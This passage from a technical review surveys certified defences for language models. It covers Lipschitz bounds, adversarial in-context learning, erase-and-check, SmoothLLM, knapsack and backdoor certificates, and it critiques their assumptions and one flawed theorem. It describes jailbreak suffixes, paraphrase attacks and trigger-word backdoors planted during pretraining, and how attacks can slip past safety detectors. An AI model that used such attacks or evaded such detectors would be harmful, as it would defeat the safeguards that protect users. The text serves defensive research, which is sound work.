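With $\alpha = 0.1$, a singular value of 1 falls by 2.7%, while one of 0.1 falls by about 0.0003%. The training algorithm, Muon, limits the size of each weight update, so one can choose $\alpha$ to cancel the largest increase an update could cause. Newhouse and colleagues prove that this keeps the weights below the cap. They have no such proof for AdamW, a more common training algorithm, because it doesn't limit updates in the same way.

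Capping the weights isn't enough, because standard attention has no overall Lipschitz bound. The researchers also scale the attention scores differently, remove layer normalization, and change the residual connections, which normally add each layer's output to its input. Even if a layer's output changes no faster than its input, the sum can change twice as fast, so after 12 layers the output could change up to 4,096 times as fast as the original input. Taking a weighted average instead of a sum avoids this growth, as long as the values inside the network stay small.

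They trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly:

| Cap on weight matrices | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy (%) | Largest value inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary transformer) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 | 14 |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 | 292 |
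| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 | 160 |

A bound of 10 roughly halves the accuracy. Matching the ordinary transformer required four times as much training text and a bound of $10^{264}$. Raising the caps increases the overall bound so much because the layers' bounds multiply. On Shakespeare's plays, a much smaller transformer reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2, but that model predicts single characters, which is far easier.

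If the winning answer leads the runner-up by $m$, and this lead can change at a rate of at most $K$, the certified radius is

$$R = \frac{m}{K}.$$

A lead of 5 gives a radius of 0.5 when $K = 10$ and $5 \times 10^{-264}$ when $K = 10^{264}$. The second radius is useless because the commonly used 32-bit numbers can't represent a nonzero change smaller than about $10^{-45}$, and no two words have embeddings that close together.

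Even a bound of 10 certifies less than it seems to. Newhouse and colleagues measure an embedding's size by its root mean square and cap it at 1. Two embeddings of that size at right angles are about 1.4 apart, so a radius of 0.5 wouldn't cover replacing one word with an unrelated one. The published bound also limits the root-mean-square change over the scores for all possible next tokens, not the change in the top token's lead over the runner-up. With 50,000 tokens, that lead could change 316 times as much as the root mean square, which would cut the radius from 0.5 to about 0.0016.

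A small Lipschitz bound is also not evidence of robustness by itself. Dividing all the 10-Lipschitz transformer's scores by ten would make it 1-Lipschitz, but the top score's lead would also shrink tenfold, so the certified radius would stay the same.

The enormous bounds probably overstate the networks' sensitivity. In the transformer with a bound of $10^{264}$, no value exceeded 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, so it operated far from the worst case. A tighter calculation might prove more robustness. Newhouse and colleagues also attacked two small image networks that had the same 45% accuracy on unaltered images but bounds of 15.2 and about 7,619. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger, but this result is empirical and doesn't involve text.

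The bound depends on the weights, so anyone can recalculate it after fine-tuning. It would stay low if fine-tuning used the same caps, including on the new final layer, but ordinary fine-tuning could raise it. Newhouse and colleagues didn't fine-tune their transformers, so it's unknown how much accuracy they would lose on a new task if the caps were kept.

### Adapting a model without changing its weights

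In-context learning adapts a model without fine-tuning, so there is no fine-tuning step that could erase robustness gained in pretraining. The model uses a few labelled examples in its prompt to label a new input, while its weights stay the same. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) proves that adversarial pretraining can make this kind of adaptation robust in a one-layer transformer with linear attention, a simplified form of attention that is easier to analyse. Adversarial pretraining on many classification tasks teaches the model to rely on whichever features of a new task are hard for an attacker to disguise. It can then learn tasks it has never seen from unaltered examples and still resist attacks on the new input.

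The proof assumes that features come in two strengths, large and small. It also bounds only the average margin under attack, which can be positive even when most answers are wrong. If the margin is 10 on a quarter of inputs and −1 on the rest, the average is 1.75 but accuracy is 25%.

The sequel, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026), removes both limitations by allowing many layers and proving results about accuracy itself. Each task has two classes whose inputs follow bell curves with opposite means. All tasks share the same means and variances before rotation, but each rotates them differently, so the model has to work out the rotation from the examples.

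When the features vary independently, the most robust classifier gives feature $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean, $\lambda_i$ is its variance, and $\tau$ is zero without an attacker and grows with the size of the attack. Suppose one feature is strong but noisy, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another is weak but precise, with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Without an attacker, the best weights are 1 and 10, so the classifier relies heavily on a feature that a tiny change can reverse. An attacker who can move the input by 0.51 makes $\tau$ equal to 1, and the best weights become 0.5 and about 0.1. Accuracy on unaltered inputs falls from 92% to 85%, but accuracy under attack rises from about 1% to 69%.

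Kumano proves that an adversarially pretrained transformer with enough layers approaches the lowest possible error under attack. After pretraining on $T$ tasks, with $N$ examples in each prompt, the remaining gap is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

Ordinary pretraining leaves a gap in robustness that even unlimited data can't close, unless the task is so simple that the best ordinary classifier is also the most robust one. A model also needs more examples to resist attack. To get equally close to the best possible error in $d$ dimensions, it needs a number of examples proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ with an attacker, but only one without.

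Experiments with six-layer transformers that use standard attention support the theory. On pairs of image classes from the Caltech-256 dataset that didn't appear in pretraining, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. These are empirical results on small models, and Kumano acknowledges that nobody knows whether the approach would be useful at the scale of modern pretraining.

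### Short attacks in training, long attacks later

In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) ask how long the attacks used in training need to be. They also analyse a single-layer linear transformer, but theirs performs linear regression, so it predicts a number instead of a class. The prompt contains $N$ ordinary examples followed by $M$ examples that an attacker can alter by a limited amount. These $M$ examples represent the suffix that an attacker adds to a harmful request.

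Fu and colleagues can't solve the exact training problem, so they assume that training minimizes an upper bound on the loss, starts from specially chosen weights, and runs indefinitely in infinitely small steps. For inputs of dimension $d$, and attacks no longer than the order of $N$, they then prove that the error under attack is at most

$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right).$$

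If the attacks become four times as long, doubling the attack length used in training keeps the last term the same. The theorem describes this rate of growth but doesn't guarantee a small error, because its full bound is always at least four times the error of a model that ignores the prompt and answers 0.

The researchers then fine-tuned five language models of seven or eight billion parameters on harmful requests with adversarial suffixes. Training with 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of attacks up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in every experiment. It was also faster than training with longer suffixes, taking 13.8 hours for Vicuna-7B instead of 20.4 hours at 50 tokens. But an attack that rewrites the request instead of adding a suffix still succeeded 42% of the time against that model. This method searches for actual tokens, unlike continuous adversarial training, but neither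 method produces a certificate.

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) reports that adversarial training made small transformers more resistant to manipulated prompts, whether it was done during pretraining or fine-tuning.

### Why these theorems aren't certificates

The theorems of Kumano and Fu and their colleagues hold only for simplified transformers and artificial data, and no deployed language model meets their assumptions. They bound averages or error rates over random inputs, often up to unknown constants, so they don't give a certified radius for a particular text. Randomized smoothing also depends on a theorem, but that theorem applies to any actual model and input.

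The theorems are still useful for choosing a training method. If adversarial pretraining helps in practice, a smoothing certificate for the resulting model could show how much, even if all the theorems' assumptions are false.

### Pretraining can also plant a backdoor

Harmful behaviour can survive fine-tuning too. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare word, then gives an answer the attacker chose. An attacker can plant a backdoor during pretraining and publish the model for others to fine-tune. Those users never see the poisoned data, and ordinary tests reveal little because the model works well on text without the trigger.

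*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certificate for this situation. The method, FRS, adds small amounts of Gaussian noise to the weights of the layers nearest the output, during and after fine-tuning. This produces 20 slightly different copies of the model, which vote on each text.

FRS also alters the text at random, but concentrates on the parts most likely to contain a trigger. It looks for them by fuzzing, a software-testing method that probes a system with altered inputs. It divides the text into segments, tries changing each one, and explores further where the changes affect the model's answer most. It then alters words in the suspicious segments with a high probability $\omega$ and leaves most other words unchanged.

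A trigger of $n$ words is completely altered with probability $\omega^n$. The certificate requires

$$p - (1 - \omega^n) > 0.5,$$

where $p$ is a deliberately low estimate of the winning answer's share of the vote. This has the same form as the rule for random masking, with $\omega^n$ in place of $\rho$. Concentrating the changes makes a large difference in theory. Raising $\omega$ from 0.5 to 0.9 allows a trigger 6.6 times as long for the same value of $\omega^n$.

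He and colleagues report larger radii than TextGuard, an earlier certified defence. Each entry in the table is the average share of a text's tokens that an attacker may change, in per cent:

| Dataset | TextGuard | FRS |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 27.51 | 34.87 |
| OffensEval (offensive language) | 29.39 | 36.95 |
| AG News | 21.68 | 29.24 |

The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the noisy copies, taken together, give the same answers on trigger-free texts as a model that was never poisoned. The user has no such model to compare them with. The second is that the search finds the trigger. If it doesn't, FRS probably leaves the trigger unchanged in most copies, and the formula no longer applies. An attacker might design a trigger that the search misses.

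The reported radii also require FRS's search to find trigger words very reliably. With 20 votes and 95% confidence, even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound on $p$ of only about 0.86. The average radius is between six and seven words in a typical 19-word SST-2 sentence. To certify seven, FRS would have to alter each trigger word with a probability of at least 94%. He et al. describe the radius as the largest share of tokens that can change while the prediction stays correct with high probability, so it is unclear whether they calculated it from the theorem or measured it in tests.

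FRS reduced the success of actual attacks. With BERT on SST-2, the strongest of three attacks succeeded 45% of the time against FRS and 53% against TextGuard. With the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, the rates were 27% and 30%. The 45% rate is hard to reconcile with an average certified radius of more than six words, because triggers are often only one or a few rare words. The assumptions behind the certificate may therefore fail quite often.

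Ordinary text certificates can cover short triggers without assuming anything about pretraining, because their proofs hold for every base classifier, including one with a backdoor. If CERT-ED certifies a text against three edits, adding a trigger of up to three words can't change the smoothed classifier's answer. The certificate doesn't show that an unpoisoned model would have given the same answer to the original text, but FRS doesn't show this either and has to assume it.

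## What has been certified for large language models against jailbreaks?

Most certificates against jailbreaks cover a safety detector, which labels a prompt as harmful or harmless, rather than the language model's reply. Smoothing suits a detector because the vote is between only two labels. A chatbot can word a refusal in many ways, and if each wording counted as a separate class, the votes would be split among them.

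One way around this is to have a second model label each reply as harmful or harmless, and to count the labels. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* uses the language model Gemma 2 to label the replies of LLaVA 1.6, which answers questions about images. The experiments add Gaussian noise only to the image, so the certificate covers changes to the image but not to the prompt.

The certificate also depends on how the labelling model errs. A theorem in the paper allows any error rate below one half, but it assumes the model is equally likely to mislabel harmful and harmless replies. Suppose 40% of the replies are harmful, and the model labels half of them harmless but labels every harmless reply correctly. Its error rate is 20%, but it labels 80% of the replies harmless when only 60% are, so a radius computed from its labels would be too large.

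Labelling replies is much less useful when the attacker changes the text. Suppose random masking hides each token with a probability of 25%, and the attacker replaces two tokens. Only about 6% of the masked copies hide both. Even if every copy of the original prompt led to a safe reply, the proof would guarantee a safe reply for only 6% of the copies of the altered prompt. That 6% can be enough for a detector, which can raise an alarm when even a small share of the copies looks harmful. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore certifies detectors.

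Such a certificate guarantees that the detector will still flag a harmful prompt after a few token changes. It doesn't cover paraphrases, which can keep the meaning while changing nearly every token, or long additions, which can defeat smoothing in practice. Against one long, natural-looking type of jailbreak, Vicuna refused 66% of harmful requests without a defence, but only 16% when Chen and colleagues randomly replaced tokens and then repaired the text. The detector checks only the prompt, so the certificate doesn't limit the harm in the reply if a prompt gets through.

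### Erase-and-check

The simplest certificate for a detector is erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs no random sampling. To guard against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the procedure runs the detector on the full prompt and on the 20 shorter versions made by removing the last 1 to 20 tokens. It flags the prompt if the detector flags any of these 21 versions.

If an attacker adds 12 tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions the detector checks is the original request. The procedure therefore catches the attack whenever the detector recognizes the original as harmful, whatever the 12 tokens are. The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is at least the detector's ordinary accuracy on them, so training the detector better raises the bound.

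Covering other insertions takes more checks. For a 50-token prompt, erasing every possible block of up to 20 consecutive tokens takes 811 checks. If the attacker can scatter just three tokens anywhere in the prompt, the number rises to 20,876. The proof doesn't cover attacks that replace a token of the original request, because erasing tokens can't restore it.

The weak point is false alarms, because a harmless prompt passes only if the detector classifies every shortened version as harmless too, and cutting off the end of a question can make it look dangerous. Kumar and colleagues used two detectors, Llama 2 with suitable instructions and a fine-tuned DistilBERT, which is a small pretrained model. To reduce false alarms, they included shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training data. This is similar to noise-matched training and involves no search for attacks. The two detectors also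 differ in size and architecture, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

A certificate against long suffixes can also be too strong. Chen and colleagues point out that a harmful request followed by "Do not answer this" may reasonably count as harmless. Erase-and-check flags it anyway, because one of the shortened versions it checks is the request alone.

### What SmoothLLM assumes

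SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, protects the language model's reply itself. It makes several copies of the prompt with random character changes and has the model answer each one. It then checks whether each answer complies with a harmful request and returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

Its guarantee assumes that an adversarial suffix stops working once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. Given $k$, one can calculate the chance that a randomly changed copy breaks the suffix, and from that the chance that most copies do. Suppose each character of a 100-character suffix has a 10% chance of changing. About 98% of copies break the suffix if $k$ is 5, so the defence almost always works, but only about 7% do if $k$ is 15, so it almost always fails.

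The defender doesn't know $k$ for future attacks, and an attacker could look for a suffix that still works after many changes. The guarantee therefore applies only to attacks whose $k$ is known and isn't a certified radius.

### The knapsack certificate

Chen and colleagues assume nothing about the attack except the number of tokens it replaces. They make random copies of the prompt by changing each token with probability $\beta$. One version of the method masks the token, and the other replaces it with a different token chosen at random from the vocabulary. A second language model then repairs each copy, much as in self-denoising, and the detector labels the result. Here $p_A$ is the share of copies of a harmful prompt that the detector flags.

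The certificate asks how small this share could become after an attacker replaces $d$ tokens. The calculation resembles the knapsack problem, a classical puzzle about packing items with different weights and values:

1. Treat every possible random copy as an item. Its weight is the probability that the original prompt produces it, and its value is the probability that the altered prompt does.
2. Choose the items that the detector flags. Their total weight must equal $p_A$, because that is the share measured on the original prompt.
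3. Make their total value as small as possible. To do this, take the items with the lowest ratio of value to weight first, and stop when the total weight reaches $p_A$. The last item may count in part.
4. Compare the total value with the detector's alarm threshold $\tau$. If it is at least $\tau$, no replacement of $d$ tokens can stop the alarm.
5. Repeat with a larger $d$ until the test fails. The last $d$ that passed is the certified radius.

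There are far too many copies to list, but all copies with the same ratio can share one entry. Masking needs only two entries. A share $\beta^d$ of the copies hides every replaced token. The altered prompt produces these copies equally often, so their ratio is 1. The other copies show at least one original token that the attacker has removed, so the altered prompt can't produce them and their ratio is 0. The worst-case detector flags this second group first, which leaves

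$$p_{\text{adv}} = p_A - (1-\beta^d).$$

This is the masking rule with $\rho = \beta^d$ and a threshold of $\tau$ instead of one half. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the detector flags 99.5% of the copies. It still flags at least 9.5% after one token is replaced, at least 0.5% after two, and possibly none after three. The certified radius is therefore two tokens if $\tau$ is 0.1%, but zero under a majority vote.

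Random replacement works slightly better than masking in theory, because any token can turn into any other, so every copy that was possible before the attack is still possible after it. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same $p_A$ and the usual values of $\beta$, its radius is never smaller than with masking. The advantage almost disappears with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Replaced tokens are also harder to repair than masked ones, because nothing marks where they are, so $p_A$ tends to be slightly lower.

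### How large are the certified radii?

Chen and colleagues tested four models as detectors on 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. They used $\beta = 0.1$ and a million random copies of each prompt, and each certificate has 99% confidence. The average radii, in replaced tokens, were:

| Detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
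| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

GPT-4o's radius of 2.02 depends on an extremely low threshold of $\tau = 0.000046$, which means that the detector raises an alarm if about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. At higher thresholds, the average over Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-4o shrinks quickly:

| Alarm threshold $\tau$ | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
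| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 (majority vote) | 0 | 0 |

A threshold this low is practical only if harmless prompts almost never trigger the detector. Chen and colleagues instructed the detectors to label unclear requests as safe. They then set the threshold on prompts from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions, using 100,000 copies of each. They didn't check it on a separate set of harmless prompts, and they say their result doesn't establish a false-alarm rate for harmless prompts in general.

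The threshold also means the detector takes a lot of computation to run. After a successful defence, the share of copies that look harmful might be barely above 0.000046. A defender who tests 1,000 copies would have less than a 5% chance of finding even one that looks harmful. It takes about 100,000 copies to raise that chance to 99%.

Llama-3-8B's larger average of 6.41 tokens comes from a more favourable setting, which imitates attacks that add a suffix. Neither the attacker nor the noise can change the first ten tokens of each prompt. Chen and colleagues append 20 copies of a padding string and apply random replacement, with $\beta = 0.25$, to everything after those ten tokens. The certificate covers an average of 6.41 replaced tokens in this region, not a suffix of that length added to an arbitrary prompt. AdvBench requests are short, so the first ten tokens may contain most of the harmful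 request, which then always reaches the detector unchanged.

Better detectors could hardly improve on this result. Even if the detector flagged all million copies of every prompt as harmful, the largest radius the test could certify at $\beta = 0.25$ would be seven tokens. More noise raises this limit. At $\beta = 0.5$, the average certified radius for Llama-3-8B is 11.47. At $\beta = 1$ it is infinite, but then the detector receives only the ten fixed tokens.

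Better detectors could help more when the attacker can change any token. At $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is four tokens, about twice GPT-4o's average. Repeating each request five times raised Llama-3-8B's average from 1.54 to 3.94, presumably because noise rarely destroys the same key word in every repetition.

For short requests, though, a radius can be too large. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens one has to remove before a request stops being harmful. By their count, a detector that followed the meaning exactly could have an average radius of at most 2.12. When GPT-4o repaired the masked copies, Llama-3-8B's average rose to 2.76, above that limit. GPT-4o can guess a harmful request from its context even after the harmful words are gone, so the detector may flag prompts that are no longer harmful.

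These results don't show whether tuning or adversarial training helps, because every certified detector is a general-purpose model given instructions. Chen and colleagues tried a Llama 3 model trained for safety detection but left it out because it raised more false alarms. They empirically tested one adversarially tuned defence, which adds optimized text to the prompt. Under their strongest adaptive attack, this defence and the other deterministic ones they tested refused at most 2% of harmful requests.

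The comparison of repair models hints that training matters. The certified radius was zero with Vicuna or Llama-3 as the repair model, because these models often repeated their instructions or wrote irrelevant text. With a diffusion language model, which learns to reconstruct corrupted text, the average radius was 1.82 for masking and 1.54 for random replacement. Chen and colleagues suggest that smaller chat models would need fine-tuning for this task.

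### Fine-tuning on masked prompts

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, fine-tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct for certification, using noise-matched rather than adversarial training. Their method, Noise-Augmented Alignment Tuning, trains the model to give the right safety label or refusal when random parts of a prompt are hidden. It hides a token by preventing the model from attending to it, so the remaining tokens keep their positions and no unfamiliar mask symbol is needed. The system instructions and chat formatting are never hidden.

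The certificate is based on a majority vote between refusing and complying over 100,000 copies of each prompt. Cheng and colleagues report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens when each copy keeps 70% of the user's tokens, but the proof doesn't support that figure. It would be seven times GPT-4o's radius in the previous experiment, and without a low alarm threshold.

As before, $\rho$ is the share of copies that hide every changed token. In the worst case, all the other votes switch sides, which reduces the margin by twice their share, so the proof correctly requires a margin of

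$$p_A - p_B > 2(1-\rho).$$

The theorem states a weaker condition,

$$p_A - p_B > 1 - 2\rho.$$

When each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token is missing from only 30% of the copies, so $\rho = 0.3$. The proof requires a margin above 1.4, which is impossible because the margin can't exceed 1. The theorem requires a margin of only 0.4.

A backdoored model shows that the weaker condition is wrong. Suppose the model refuses every copy of a harmful prompt, so the margin is 1, but complies whenever a certain trigger token is present. An attacker who replaces one token with the trigger changes 70% of the votes, and the attack succeeds. Cheng and colleagues describe such a model when they argue that their bound is tight.

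The next table compares their reported median radii with the largest radius that the proof would allow, even if every vote agreed:

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius under the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 |
| 10% | 28 | 6 |

The theorem's weaker condition doesn't explain the reported radii either. With 100,000 copies and the paper's 99.9% confidence level, it allows a radius of at most seven tokens at 70% retention, which is below both the reported average of 14.6 and the median of 8.

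The tuning may still raise $p_A$, but the tables don't show whether it does, because they don't include results for the same smoothing method without the tuning. The paper also reports that the full method cut the success rate of one attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. That result is empirical, and the tuning, masking and vote could each have contributed to it.

A valid majority-vote certificate would require hiding more than half of the tokens, which makes ordinary questions hard to answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy was 67.9% with 70% of the tokens kept and 34.2% with 10% kept, compared with 25% for guessing. A separate detector would avoid this loss of accuracy, since only the detector would read masked prompts and the chat model could read the full text.

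### Searching for a better prompt

Adding words to the prompt can also make a model more accurate on masked text, without changing its weights. *CR-UTP* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) searches for these words with a small language model, which is rewarded for correct answers on masked sentences and for matching the predictions that the original prompt gives on complete sentences. Five of the resulting prompts then vote on each masked copy.

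The tasks are classifying reviews and news, not detecting jailbreaks. With RoBERTa and 70% of the words masked, accuracy on unaltered texts rose from 76.1% to 85.6% on Yelp reviews and from 80.9% to 84.3% on AG News. Accuracy on SST-2 reached 85.7%, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives the starting accuracy as 70.5% in one table and about 81% in another.

Higher accuracy on masked text should raise $p_A$, but the main results are accuracies and attack success rates, not certified radii. At 70% masking, a majority vote can certify at most one replaced word, because only 49% of the masked copies hide any given pair of words. Masking certificates don't cover the universal attacks that Lou and colleagues mainly want to stop, which insert the same trigger words into every text. A jailbreak detector could use the same kind of prompt search, which took 3.8 hours on a single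 graphics card for SST-2.

### Attacks on text and images together

Many chat models also accept images, and an attacker can change both inputs at once. Separate certificates for the text and the image don't guarantee robustness to a joint attack. Suppose 85% of the votes are for "harmful", and the permitted changes to either input alone can flip at most 30% of the votes. Either attack alone would leave at least 55% for "harmful", but both together could push the share below half.

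*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a joint certificate for a given number of token changes and a given $\ell_2$ change to the image. The method ranks noisy text–image pairs by how much more likely the attack makes them, as the knapsack method does for noisy texts. The paper applies it to cases where the text and image are harmless separately but harmful together, such as a caption that becomes hateful next to a particular picture.

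They too use an alarm threshold far below one half. For an attack on the image alone, the radius is

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right).$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.95$, lowering the threshold from 50% to 1% raises the radius from 0.82 to 1.99, with the same model and noise. Radii for safety detectors are therefore comparable only at the same threshold, and a fair comparison also has to report false alarms.

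### What does a certificate cost?

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* reports the most detailed timings for a large model, LLaVA. On four A100 graphics processors, LLaVA took 1.6 seconds to respond to up to about 50 noisy copies of an image, which the processors can handle at once. A hundred copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38. These times assume that no other users need the processors.

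With 100 copies, the average radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 copies and half of that with 10,000. The paper's approximation for the share of the ideal radius that remains with $n$ copies is

$$1 - \frac{1.64\,z}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $z$ is about 3.3 at the confidence level used. It gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000, so most of the benefit comes early.

Certificates for text need far more copies. With masking at $\beta = 0.1$ and the threshold that Chen and colleagues use, 100 copies can certify robustness to at most one replaced token, 1,000 to at most two, 10,000 to at most three and 100,000 to at most four. Each additional token requires ten times as many copies because only a tenth as many copies hide all the replaced tokens.

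At LLaVA's speed, a million copies would take more than ten hours per prompt. A detector is faster because it writes one word instead of a full reply, but Chen and colleagues still needed about two weeks on eight H800 processors to compute all their certificates, with only 50 prompts for each combination of detector and noise. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 copies per prompt and needed about 450 processor-hours. Lou and colleagues certify a sentence in about eight seconds, but they use only 1,000 copies and a much smaller model, RoBERTa.
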